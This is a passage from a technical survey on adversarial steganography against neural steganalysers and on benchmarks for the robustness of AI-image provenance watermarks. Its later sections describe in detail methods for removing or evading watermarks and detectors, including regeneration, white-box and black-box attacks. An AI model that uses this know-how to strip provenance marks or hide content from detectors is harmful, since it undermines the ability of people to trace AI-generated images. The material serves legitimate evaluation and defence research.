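A further test shows that an unaware detector can make an embedder look much more secure than it is. With the adjustable group fixed at half the coefficients, the unaware XuNet had an error of 56.9%, nearly as high as before. After retraining, its error was 18.7%, the same as for plain J-UNIWARD.

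Tang and colleagues then ran five rounds. In each round, the embedder attacked a detector trained on the previous round's stego images, and they trained a new detector on the resulting images. The embedder always beat the detector it attacked, with errors between 58.5% and 62.3%. But the retrained detector's error fell from 25.8% in the first round to 23.2% in the fifth, so the stego images became slightly easier to detect after retraining.

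### Choosing a strategy without knowing the opponent's

The warden may know that Anna uses ADV-EMB, but the right training images depend on $\beta$, the share of coefficients she adjusts. Anna's best $\beta$ depends in turn on which images the warden trained on. Shi and colleagues treat this as a game in which Anna chooses $\beta_A$ for embedding, the warden chooses $\beta_W$ for training, and neither sees the other's choice.

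The warden wants to minimise the average error, while Anna only cares about missed detections, since false alarms on other people's pictures don't affect her. Their interests are therefore not exact opposites, which usually makes a game harder to solve. Here it doesn't, because the average error is

$$P_e(\beta_A,\beta_W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{FA}(\beta_W) + P_{MD}(\beta_A,\beta_W)\right)$$

and Anna's choice has no influence on the false-alarm term. Whatever the warden does, the $\beta_A$ that gives the most missed detections also gives the highest average error. Shi and colleagues could therefore solve the simpler game in which Anna tries to raise $P_e$ and the warden tries to lower it.

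Suppose each side has just two options, with these invented error rates:

| | Warden trains on small $\beta$ | Warden trains on large $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Anna uses small $\beta$ | 20% | 30% |
| Anna uses large $\beta$ | 40% | 10% |

If Anna always used a large $\beta$, the warden would train for it and the error would be 10%, or 20% if she always used a small one. If she instead chooses at random, using a small $\beta$ three times out of four, the average error is 25% whatever the warden does. The warden can keep the average from exceeding 25% by using each detector half the time. Neither can then improve by changing plans alone, so this pair of plans is an equilibrium.

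In the actual game, Shi and colleagues used S-UNIWARD costs and an earlier XuNet for uncompressed images. Anna's best strategy was again a compromise, since a larger $\beta$ does more to mislead the detector but leaves more traces of the attack. They also found that the warden did better with a single detector trained on a mixture of $\beta$ values in their equilibrium proportions. A benchmark that trains its steganalyser on only one setting of an adjustable embedder may therefore underestimate what a warden can do.

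### The min-max protocol

Bernard, Bas, Klein and Pevný made a harsher assumption. In their game, Anna publishes her embedder and the warden then trains the best possible detector against it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other replies. Anna's problem is

$$\min_{\text{embedder}}\ \max_{\text{detector}}\ \text{accuracy}$$

where accuracy is one minus the average error. Nobody can search all embedders and all detectors, so the min-max protocol approximates the solution in rounds. Anna plays both sides on her own computer before sending anything.

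- **Round 0.** Anna makes a J-UNIWARD version of every cover and trains a detector, $f^0$, to distinguish these versions from the covers.
- **Round 1.** ADV-EMB makes another version of each cover, aimed at $f^0$. Anna runs $f^0$ on both versions and keeps whichever has the lower score. She then trains a new detector, $f^1$, on the covers and the versions she kept.
- **Round 2.** ADV-EMB makes a third version, aimed at $f^1$. Both detectors score all three versions. Anna notes the higher of the two scores for each version and keeps the version for which that number is lowest. These images train $f^2$.
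- **Later rounds.** Each round adds one version of every cover and one detector, and all the earlier detectors stay in the pool.

In round 2, the scores for one picture might look like this, with 1 meaning "certainly stego":

| Version | $f^0$ | $f^1$ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Aimed at $f^0$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Aimed at $f^1$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Anna keeps the version aimed at $f^0$. In the earlier five-round contest, she would have sent the version aimed at $f^1$, which fools the newest detector but not the old one. The main difference between the two procedures is that Anna now takes past detectors into account.

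It is also the basis of a convergence proof. For any given image, adding a detector to the pool can raise the highest score but never lower it, and the score can't exceed 1, so the highest score must converge. The proof rules out endless cycling through the same detectors. It doesn't show that the final embedder will be hard to detect, or even that the error will rise in every round.

Bernard and colleagues tested the protocol on 512 by 512 pixel BOSSbase photographs, with 4,000 image pairs for training and 5,000 for testing. At JPEG quality 75 and 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient, XuNet's error rose from 7.1% for J-UNIWARD to 20.7% after eight rounds. At quality 95, it rose from 23.4% to 49.2% by the third round, barely better than guessing. Their online summary mistakenly attributes the 7.1% to SRNet. The paper's abstract and results table both give that figure for XuNet, and SRNet's starting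 error was 6.3%.

The rise to 20.7% came from a case that favoured Anna, because the final warden used the same network design she had practised against. The paper also reports tests of wardens with other detectors at quality 75. The last three columns of the table below show the error after eight rounds, depending on which networks Anna used in the protocol.

| Warden's detector | J-UNIWARD | Anna used XuNet | Anna used SRNet | Anna used both |
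|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuNet | 7.1% | 20.7% | 14.2% | 20.6% |
| SRNet | 6.3% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| DCTR | 16.5% | 25.6% | 20.6% | 28.3% |
| GFR | 10.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% | 29.2% |

The error rose for every detector, including those Anna had never trained against. This counts against an old worry that fixing one weakness in an embedder would merely create another. But a sensible warden would use the best detector available, which was SRNet for the embedder trained on XuNet, with an error of 12.2%. Training against both networks raised the lowest error to 16.3%, which is a better measure of Anna's progress than the more widely quoted 20.7%.

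The protocol also has practical drawbacks. Training XuNet took about 20 hours per round, and making the adversarial images took another five. The result depends on the source of the images, so Anna would have to run the whole protocol again to use pictures of a different size.

### Backpack attacks all the detectors at once

ADV-EMB works poorly with the min-max protocol. It computes the gradients once, for one detector, and adjusts the costs by a fixed factor. In *Backpack*, Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022) ran every detector from the protocol on every set of adversarial images. Each set typically fooled only the latest detector, and the earlier ones could still recognise the images without retraining. Min-max could choose the best available version of an image, but ADV-EMB seldom produced one that evaded every detector.

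Backpack instead improves the embedding costs in many small steps, each against the detector in the pool that rates the image most likely to contain a hidden message. This is difficult because embedding changes are whole numbers. A slight adjustment to a cost usually has no effect on the change to a coefficient and occasionally flips it from 0 to 1, so the program has no useful gradient to follow.

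To get round this, Backpack rewrites the random draw. For each possible change $j$, which can be −1, 0 or 1, it takes the logarithm of the probability $\pi^j$ and adds a random number $g^j$ from a particular distribution, named after Emil Gumbel. Choosing the $j$ with the largest total gives exactly the right probabilities:

$$b = \arg\max_{j}\,\left(g^j + \ln \pi^j\right)$$

The program then replaces this hard choice with a weighted average:

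$$\tilde b = \sum_j j\,w^j, \qquad w^j = \frac{\exp\left((g^j+\ln\pi^j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((g^k+\ln\pi^k)/\tau\right)}$$

The average varies smoothly with the costs, so it has a usable gradient. At a high temperature $\tau$, the changes are fractions that no real image could contain. As $\tau$ falls, they approach whole numbers. Backpack halves $\tau$ whenever the fractional version evades all the detectors. It stops once the version with whole-number changes also evades them, meaning that no detector gives the stego image a higher suspicion score than the cover. It also recalculates $\lambda$ at each step to keep the payload the same.

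*Optimizing Additive Approximations of Non-Additive Distortion Functions*, an earlier version of the work by Bernard, Bas and colleagues, compares the methods at 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient. At quality 100, XuNet's error was 16.9% on J-UNIWARD, 26.5% on ADV-EMB under min-max and 37.3% on Backpack. The full results include detectors that Anna hadn't used.

| JPEG quality | Embedder | XuNet | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
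|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | J-UNIWARD | 16.9% | 13.1% | 26.6% | 26.8% |
| 100 | ADV-EMB, 8 rounds | 26.5% | 18.9% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| 100 | Backpack, 8 rounds | 37.3% | 25.3% | 30.7% | 37.3% |
| 75 | J-UNIWARD | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| 75 | ADV-EMB, 7 rounds | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| 75 | Backpack, 7 rounds | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

Backpack did better than ADV-EMB in every column. In the bottom row, XuNet had an error of 47.6%, while SRNet, trained on the same kind of images, had an error of 15.6%. A benchmark that used only XuNet would therefore wrongly suggest that the images were almost undetectable.

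At quality 100, ADV-EMB left DCTR's error unchanged at about 26.5%. Bernard and colleagues suspect that DCTR was picking up rounding effects that occur at this quality and that XuNet can't detect. Optimising an embedder against XuNet doesn't push it to remove traces that XuNet can't detect.

In the 2022 paper, Anna also practised against three network designs at once: XuNet, SRNet and EfficientNet, one of the ImageNet-trained networks that have done well in steganalysis. By the third round, optimising the costs took an average of 16 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, one card would need about 112 days for the 10,000 images in BOSSbase. Most benchmarks could use this method only on small collections or with a great deal of hardware.

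### Retrain the detector whenever the embedder changes

All these results support the rule that whenever the embedder changes, the tester must train a new detector on its output before reporting a score. Otherwise the score mostly measures how unfamiliar the new images are to the old detector. ADV-EMB scored 58.5% against the unaware XuNet and 25.8% against the retrained one with the same stego images, and only the lower figure reflects what a prepared warden could achieve.

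The rule also applies to embedders that don't attack a detector. The Stego Battlefield comparison showed that a detector can fail on a method simply because it wasn't trained on that method.

How the tester retrains the detector also matters. Continuing from the previous detector's weights saves time, but Bernard and colleagues found that detectors trained from random weights had lower errors. They suspect that the others got stuck near their old solutions. A tester who only updates an old detector may therefore mistake the detector's poor training for a strength of the embedder. A careful tester would also train several kinds of detector and report the lowest error among them.

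Wu and Wang have built the retraining rule into an automated search for new cost functions. They give a large language model the code of an existing function, at first a classical hand-designed one, and instruct it to improve the code. Pretrained steganalysers quickly score each new program, and the model then rewrites the better ones. The search favours shorter programs because long ones are more likely to contain mistakes. Wu and Wang then train a new SRNet on the stego images from each program that scores well, and rank the programs by how accurately SRNet detects their images.

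The low-compute test with old detectors is reasonable here because it only narrows the field, and the final selection uses the retrained SRNet. Wu and Wang report that the best functions resist steganalysis significantly better than existing ones. These functions are content-adaptive in form, since they calculate embedding costs from the cover alone, but the search that produced them adapted to detectors. SRNet strongly influences which functions are selected, so the experience with XuNet suggests testing the best ones on other detector designs as well.

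In this contest, every stego image goes straight from the embedder to the steganalyser without being recompressed, cropped or resized. Tang and colleagues, like the developers of Backpack, also simulated the embedding changes, so there was no message to recover. The scores therefore wouldn't penalise a cost function that placed every change where the next JPEG compression would erase it.

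## Robustness and how provenance watermarks are tested

A watermark tester starts where those steganalysis experiments stop, by changing the marked image.

### Why one percentage isn't enough

Let $I_w$ be a marked image, $T$ a change such as compression, and $s_K$ the score that the detector computes with the key $K$. The mark's robustness to $T$ is the share of changed images that the detector still recognises:

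$$R_\alpha(T) = \Pr\left[s_K(T(I_w)) > \tau_\alpha\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \Pr\left[s_K(I) > \tau_\alpha\right] \le \alpha$$

The condition on the right sets the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ so that the false-alarm rate on unmarked images $I$ is at most a chosen $\alpha$. The tester also has to report how much $T$ damaged the image, for example as the PSNR between $I_w$ and $T(I_w)$.

Suppose a company hides the same 100 bits in all its pictures, and its detector counts how many it can read correctly. An unmarked picture matches about 50 of them by chance. After a certain change, each bit in a marked picture still has a 70% chance of coming out right. If the bits are independent, the detection rate depends on the false-alarm rate like this:

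| False alarms allowed | Matching bits required | Marked pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | about 95% |
| 0.1% | 66 | about 84% |
| one in a million | 74 | about 22% |

All three rows describe the same pictures, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. The quality loss matters just as much, because painting a picture solid grey removes any watermark. A survival rate of 22% shows that the watermark is weak if the marks were removed by unnoticeable compression, but an attacker gains nothing by removing them with a change that leaves the lighthouse unrecognisable.

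Adding the watermark also reduces image quality somewhat. A stronger watermark is easier to detect after the image is damaged, so a fair comparison either gives all the watermarks the same strength or reports how visible each one is.

Unlike in the example, the bits a real decoder reads from unmarked images usually aren't fair coin flips, so Gowal and colleagues set thresholds by running the detector on large numbers of real images. They also insist on a single threshold for all changes, because someone running a detector in practice doesn't know how an image has been changed. Choosing a new threshold for each change makes a watermark look more robust than it is.

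*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misleading scores. The SSL watermark had a higher bit accuracy than Adobe's TrustMark and a higher AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds. But SSL's decoder often matched more than 70% of the bits in unmarked images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected only 1.8% of marked images after one kind of editing, compared with 9.2% for TrustMark.

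### Kinds of change and levels of access

Ordinary distortions are changes that people and websites routinely make, such as compression, cropping, rotation, blurring and colour filters. Some weaken the hidden signal, while others move it away from the position the detector checks. Regeneration passes the image through a generative model that rebuilds it with similar content. The rebuilt image need not contain faint patterns that don't affect what the picture shows, so the watermark may disappear. Adversarial changes target the watermark's detector, much as ADV-EMB's changes target a steganalyser.

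An attacker's options depend on their access to the detector. The names in the last column come from *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026), which compares watermarks at all four levels.

| The attacker has | How the attacker knows whether a change worked | Name |
|---|---|---|
| no detector | no way to know | blind |
| a proxy | a substitute program gives a rough indication | oracle |
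| yes-or-no answers | the real detector gives its verdict on each altered copy | black-box |
| the full model | the attacker can compute how the detector responds to any change | white-box |

Other authors use these names differently, so a claim that a watermark resists black-box attacks could mean several things. In the black-box track of *Erasing the Invisible*, a 2024 watermark-removal contest, entrants didn't know which watermark they faced. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker whose image encoder is unrelated to the verifier's, and treats access to the detector's output separately. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) do assume in *AI-generated Image Detection* that a black-box attacker can query the detector, but they distinguish detectors that return only yes or no from those that also return a score, which gives the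 attacker more information.

When a provider keeps its detector private, outsiders can only alter images without seeing how the detector responds, or test their changes on a substitute detector. For SynthID, they can also get some results from the real detector through Google's public platform. Gowal and colleagues say their main aim is to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale, which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the full model.

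### WAVES and the three places to put a mark

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the first of the large recent benchmarks, tested 26 attacks on three watermarks that work very differently. StegaStamp is a post-hoc mark designed to survive in the physical world. Stable Signature alters the generator's image decoder so that every picture comes out marked. Tree-Ring is a seed-based mark that places a pattern in the diffusion model's starting noise.

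An and colleagues used 5,000 images from each of three collections. They ran the attacks at several strengths, measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and plotted the detection rate against a quality score that combined eight measures. The plots show how much an attacker had to damage the image to bring detection below, say, 95%. The table gives the average detection rate over all the strengths tested, including severe ones.

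| Change | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| One regeneration by a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Adversarial, using the generator's own image encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, using a substitute detector | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

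Each watermark's weak points depend on where it puts the signal. Regeneration almost erased Stable Signature's mark because the picture was rebuilt by a different decoder that doesn't add the mark. Tree-Ring's detector uses an image encoder to work back from the picture to the starting noise, so changes that disturb the encoder's output hide the mark even when they barely alter the picture. For this reason, An and colleagues warn against using publicly available encoders, as many companies do.

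For the attack in the last row, An and colleagues trained the substitute detector to distinguish a generator's marked pictures from its unmarked ones, so it was in effect a steganalyser. It was accurate even for Stable Signature and StegaStamp, yet image changes that fooled it had almost no effect on the real detectors. An attacker who can detect a mark therefore can't necessarily remove it, at least when using one standard network and without knowing the watermarking algorithm. The attack did work on Tree-Ring, but it disturbed the encoder's output as a whole and didn't isolate the mark.

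When An and colleagues trained another substitute on marked AI images and ordinary photographs, the attack failed completely against all three watermarks. They suspect that this substitute learned to tell AI images from photographs. The same problem complicated the CRoSS scores in Stego Battlefield.

StegaStamp did best overall, but some of its lead may come from having a stronger, more visible mark, because WAVES didn't adjust the watermarks to equal strength. Lu and colleagues measured a PSNR of only 29.7 dB between StegaStamp's marked images and the originals, compared with 41.3 dB for TrustMark.

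### W-Bench and editing with generative models

W-Bench, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether watermarks survive editing with a generative model. They tested eleven existing watermarks and two versions of their own, called VINE, on 10,000 images. The edits included regeneration, written instructions that could affect the whole image, changes to a selected area, and turning the image into a short video. The table shows some of the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

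| Watermark | PSNR of marked image | Regeneration | UltraEdit, whole image | UltraEdit, selected area | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 27.4 dB | 99.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 13.6% |
| StegaStamp | 29.7 dB | 91.1% | 51.2% | 98.8% | 30.9% |
| VINE-Robust | 37.3 dB | 99.7% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 36.3% |
| VINE-Base | 40.5 dB | 91.0% | 80.9% | 99.6% | 25.4% |
| DWTDCT | 40.5 dB | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
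| TrustMark | 41.3 dB | 9.2% | 43.5% | 76.6% | 39.6% |

DWTDCT, an older method without neural networks, and VINE-Base change the image by the same amount, but regeneration almost always removes the DWTDCT watermark and almost never removes the VINE-Base one. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to whether a watermark will survive. Survival also depends on the kind of edit. MBRS nearly always survived UltraEdit when the edit was limited to a selected area, but rarely when UltraEdit could alter the whole image.

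Lu and colleagues looked for the reason by adding a ring-shaped pattern to an image's frequency spectrum. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. They edited the image with and without the pattern, then compared the spectra of the two results:

$$\left|\,\mathcal{F}(\epsilon(x_w)) - \mathcal{F}(\epsilon(x_o))\,\right|$$

Here $x_o$ is the original, $x_w$ the version with the pattern, $\epsilon$ the edit and $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform. Most of the editing methods removed the pattern from middle and high frequencies but left it largely intact at low ones. Blurring had a similar effect, so Lu and colleagues trained VINE on blurred images, which took much less computation than running an editing model during training. VINE-Robust was then trained further with one of the benchmark's own editors, Instruct-Pix2Pix, so its 97.5%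 detection rate against that editor is weaker evidence of robustness than its results against the others.

Later work confirms that results from one editor don't carry over to another. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports that existing robust watermarks survive some text-guided editors and fail with others, and that retraining the decoder on edited images doesn't recover the lost marks. The proposed remedy, SafeMark, makes the editing process preserve the mark and raises detection to 97.8–100% with the editor FLUX.1 Kontext. This could help honest users, but someone who wants to remove a mark can choose an editor without SafeMark.

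Two more benchmarks appeared in the autumn of 2026. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robustness and protection against attacks together. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) focuses on edits by diffusion models and related flow models.

### Erasing the Invisible

WAVES also inspired a public contest, *Erasing the Invisible*, which was part of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. A benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, but people can revise theirs after seeing how well they worked. Teams had to remove watermarks from images while damaging the images as little as possible. Those in the black-box track knew nothing about the watermarks, while those in the "beige-box" track had labels showing which method had marked each image.

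*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, describes a watermark-removal competition that drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping visual quality high. Human judges chose the final winners, so a team couldn't win by exploiting a flaw in the automatic quality scores.

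These attackers had somewhat more help than the track names suggest, because the contest gave them real-time feedback. They could learn from each submission, which someone facing a truly private detector couldn't do. The result still shows how far a motivated group can get without having the detector itself, and a provider that has only tested a fixed list of distortions has no comparable evidence.

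### Marks on part of a picture

Pictures increasingly combine material from several sources, so some newer watermarks mark only one object or region. In September 2026, Yao, Poór and colleagues tested five of these methods with 55 changes on 800 images (*What Breaks Local Watermarks?*). They didn't tune any change to a particular watermark, so an attacker could cause the failures they found without a detector.

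The methods carry between 32 and 256 bits, which makes raw bit accuracy hard to compare. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate how likely random guessing would be to get at least as many bits right. If $k$ of $n$ bits are correct, the evidence score is

$$-\log_{10}\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}(n, 0.5) \ge k\right]$$

By this formula, 22 correct bits out of 32 score 1.6, while 70 out of 100, nearly the same proportion, score 4.4. A threshold of 3 corresponds to a theoretical false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

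MaskWM was the only method that scored above 3 in all five groups of ordinary signal distortions, with average scores between 11.5 and 15.3, but it also altered the images most. It failed when the image moved out of alignment in certain ways. Flipping the image along its diagonal reduced its score to 0.48. Adding a second signal that helps the detector straighten the image raised this to 12.41, but it didn't help with an upside-down image and lowered MaskWM's PSNR by about 7 dB.

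Generative edits did more damage than their apparent size suggests. When Yao and colleagues had a diffusion model repaint a randomly chosen area, all five methods scored below 3, and MaskWM's score stayed near zero even when the repainted area didn't touch the marked one. The model had rebuilt the whole picture, including the parts that looked unchanged. When Yao and colleagues copied the original pixels back outside the repainted area, MaskWM's score returned to between 14.6 and 17.5.

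MaskWM's score after these edits was also lower when the marked region contained many edges, falling from 1.53 in the smoothest fifth of regions to 0.36 in the busiest fifth. Content-adaptive embedders prefer busy regions, so the regions best suited to steganography may be poor places for a provenance mark. This is only weak evidence, because all these scores are well below 3 and the mark had already failed in practice.

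### Google DeepMind's test of SynthID-O

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the partner version, with seven other watermark models. They used 10,000 photographs and 30 everyday changes, including filters, overlaid text, noise, rotation and combinations of several changes. They ran the test once with the strength of each change picked at random and once with every change at its most severe setting. They set each detector's threshold so that unmarked images raised false alarms 0.1% of the time on average after the severe changes.

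SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe changes. The next best model, Meta's WAM, detected 90.62% and 83.37%. The gap was widest for severe combinations of changes, where SynthID-O detected 98.06% and WAM 55.96%. StegaStamp, which performed strongly in WAVES, detected only about 25% after rotations, crops and other spatial changes, even at random strengths.

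People rated the visual quality of 1,000 AI-generated pictures, giving 10,000 ratings per model. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most. The ratings often differed from automatic measures such as PSNR. For example, one version of TrustMark scored well on those measures but badly with people, who noticed small flaws that the measures did not capture.

Google DeepMind ran this evaluation on its own product and chose the changes, but the larger limitation is that the published scores cover only everyday changes. Gowal and colleagues say they tested the system against deliberate attacks, including weak forms of regeneration, but they give no detection rates for them. The 99.72% is good evidence that SynthID-O survives ordinary handling, but it is little help in predicting how the watermark would have performed in Erasing the Invisible.

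### A 2008 watermark against two neural networks

Gesny and Giboulot compared two modern neural-network watermarks, Meta's VideoSeal and Adobe's TrustMark, with Broken-Arrows, which Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas published in 2008. They marked 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and scaled every mark to a PSNR of 42 dB, a typical change of about two grey levels out of 256. They set the false-alarm rate at one in a million, following the BOWS2 contest.

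They also gave all three watermarks the same kind of detector. It turns the image into a list of $M$ numbers, treats the list as an arrow $r$ in $M$-dimensional space, and measures the angle $\theta$ between this arrow and a secret one, $k$, of length 1:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|r^{\mathsf T}k|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

The detector reports a mark if the angle is small enough, so the arrows that count as marked form a cone around $k$. In a space with many dimensions, two random arrows are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the cone can be wide without causing many false alarms. Broken-Arrows uses 128 dimensions and 50 secret cones. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, each cone can extend about 62 degrees from its centre.

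The watermarks differ in how they get the numbers. Broken-Arrows uses secret weights to combine about 60,000 wavelet coefficients, which describe the image's detail at several scales. VideoSeal and TrustMark use the outputs of their neural-network decoders, one number for each bit they were built to carry, and $k$ represents the expected message. With the same visible strength and the same type of detector, any large difference in the results probably comes from how each watermark gets its numbers.

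| The attacker has | Result |
|---|---|
| no detector | all three survive until the attack brings PSNR down to about 30 dB or less |
| a proxy | Broken-Arrows is safest above 35 dB, VideoSeal if the attacker accepts more damage |
| 2,000 yes-or-no answers per image | removing both neural marks from every image takes far less damage than removing Broken-Arrows, a gap of nearly 15 dB |
| the full model | about 60 dB is enough to remove the neural marks, against about 40 dB for Broken-Arrows |

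The PSNR figures in the table compare the attacked image with the marked one, so a higher figure means the attacker did less damage. At 60 dB, the typical change is a quarter of a grey level, about the size of the error from rounding pixel values to whole numbers. That is roughly one-eighth of the change Broken-Arrows made when it added the mark. At 40 dB, the typical change is about two and a half levels, so an attacker has to alter the image slightly more than Broken-Arrows did.

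Without a detector, the attacker can't target the weak points of a particular watermark. The damage from compression and regeneration doesn't depend on which detector is used afterwards, and the three watermarks started at equal strength. Regeneration worked equally well against all three. VideoSeal was the most robust overall by a small margin, and TrustMark was the least robust because very heavy JPEG compression could remove it.

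An attacker with access to the detector can search for the smallest change that makes detection fail. VideoSeal and TrustMark were trained on a finite set of images and distortions, and Gesny and Giboulot argue that this leaves blind spots, which are images very close to a marked one that the network fails to recognise. Ordinary distortions seldom produce such an image, but an attacker who can compute the network's responses can easily find one. Broken-Arrows has no such blind spots, because the numbers it computes are weighted sums and the edge of its cone is a simple surface. The location of that edge is known, so the embedder uses its whole budget to push the image as far inside the cone as it can.

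For Broken-Arrows, the first altered copies to escape detection were already more distorted than those for VideoSeal, and the search improved on them only slowly. Yes-or-no answers from the detector might have been expected to help more, since the attack suits simple detectors like this one.

Broken-Arrows had a weakness against proxy attacks. Part of its mark sits in medium-scale detail, which the image-compression network in one of these attacks discards. The W-Bench frequency experiments point to the same danger.

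The study left out cropping, rotation and other geometric changes, which modern watermarks usually handle and are a large part of everyday editing. It tested only whether a mark was present, although VideoSeal and TrustMark were built to carry long messages. The images were photographs, and 200 of them are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. That rate relies on the mathematics of the cone and on a statistical correction to the neural decoders' outputs. Gesny and Giboulot also used a new key for every image, so an attacker couldn't learn anything by comparing images with the same key.

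### What steganalysis benchmarks leave out

A typical steganalysis benchmark has no place to record most of the measurements that these tests depend on:

- how often the key holder's detector finds the mark after a change, and how often it raises a false alarm on unmarked images that have undergone the same change
- how strong the change has to be before detection fails
- how much the picture suffers in the process, preferably according to human viewers
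- whether the detector can cope with a picture that someone has cropped, rotated or flipped
- what access the attacker had, and how many answers from the detector the attack needed

Stego Battlefield's recovery and upload tests cover a small part of the first item. A tester with a working embedder and decoder could add the rest, but those additions would form a second benchmark alongside the steganalysis score.

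Gesny and Giboulot's comparison shows another problem with using a single score. VideoSeal was the most robust of the three watermarks against blind changes, but it was much weaker than Broken-Arrows once the attacker had the detector. A steganalyser would give each watermark one detection error, and a ranking based on that error could not match both robustness rankings.

The watermark benchmarks also don't show whether the watermarks that best escape steganalysis tend to survive, because they rank watermarks by survival and visible quality. The closest comparison comes from the substitute detectors in WAVES, where StegaStamp and Stable Signature were easy to detect but still withstood the attacks built on that detection.

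## Watermarks written by a generative model, where no original image exists

A tester would have to run provenance watermarks through the steganalysis protocol to find out whether the ones that best escape steganalysis also tend to be robust. That protocol starts with a cover, the original image without a watermark, which may not exist when the watermark is written during generation.

### Three places to add the mark

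A post-hoc mark such as SynthID fits the protocol well. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) points out that anyone with the original can always tell that the marked copy differs from it. Steganalysis avoids this problem because the warden never sees the cover.

Stable Signature puts the mark in the image decoder. Its developers train an extractor to read a short message from an image, then fine-tune the decoder until the extractor reads the same chosen message, usually 48 bits, from every picture the decoder makes. They can then check a picture by running only the extractor. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the scheme in *T2SMark* by fine-tuning a decoder for 100 steps on 400 photographs. A tester who has both the original and fine-tuned decoders can still make something close to a pair of original and watermarked images by decoding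 the same latent with both.

A seed-based watermark goes in even earlier, in the random noise that the diffusion model starts from. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from 16,384 random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A seed-based scheme chooses these numbers so that they contain a pattern, and leaves the model unchanged.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such scheme, Tree-Ring. It takes the Fourier transform of the noise, overwrites the values in a disc around the lowest frequencies with a key pattern, and transforms the result back. The pattern can be all zeros, a fixed set of random values, or concentric rings that each have a single value, which helps the mark survive rotation. Tree-Ring carries no message, so the detector only tests whether the mark is present.

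Gaussian Shading, by Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), carries 256 bits in the signs of the noise:

1. The program repeats the message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers.
2. It encrypts these bits with ChaCha20, a standard stream cipher. The cipher combines them with a keystream, a long string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key.
3. Each encrypted bit $i$ selects one half of the bell curve. The program draws a random $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

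$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share of the area under the bell curve into the matching point on the axis. If $u$ is 0.4, an encrypted 1 gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.7)$, or about 0.52, and an encrypted 0 gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.2)$, or about −0.84. The bit fixes the sign, and chance fixes the size.

### Recovering the starting noise

To find a seed-based mark, the detector has to work back from the picture to the noise. This is possible because many samplers, including the widely used DDIM, add no new randomness along the way, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. At each step, the network estimates the noise $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ in the current latent, and the sampler uses this to estimate the clean latent:

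$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It then mixes the estimated noise back in, at the slightly lower level of the next step:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Inversion uses the same two formulas but mixes the noise in at the higher level, $t+1$. It would be exact if the network's noise estimate were the same at consecutive steps, and the estimates are nearly the same. The detector converts the picture to a latent with the model's image encoder, then repeats the inversion step up to the highest noise level, which gives an approximation of the starting noise. The prompt isn't available to the detector, so it uses an empty one. Yang, Fang and colleagues used ten steps and found that any number from 5 to 100 worked about as well.

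The recovered noise contains errors even if nobody has edited the image. In *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) measured the variance of these errors on three newer generators as 0.21 to 0.35, compared with 1 for the noise itself. If the errors follow a bell curve, they flip about 14% to 17% of the signs. Gaussian Shading can easily tolerate this because its detector decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit, of which about ten will be wrong.

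Tree-Ring's detector measures how far the recovered values in the disc are from the key pattern and calculates how often an unmarked image would come that close by chance. The calculation assumes that inverting an ordinary photograph also gives bell-curve noise, which Wen and colleagues found to be roughly true.

### What replaces the cover

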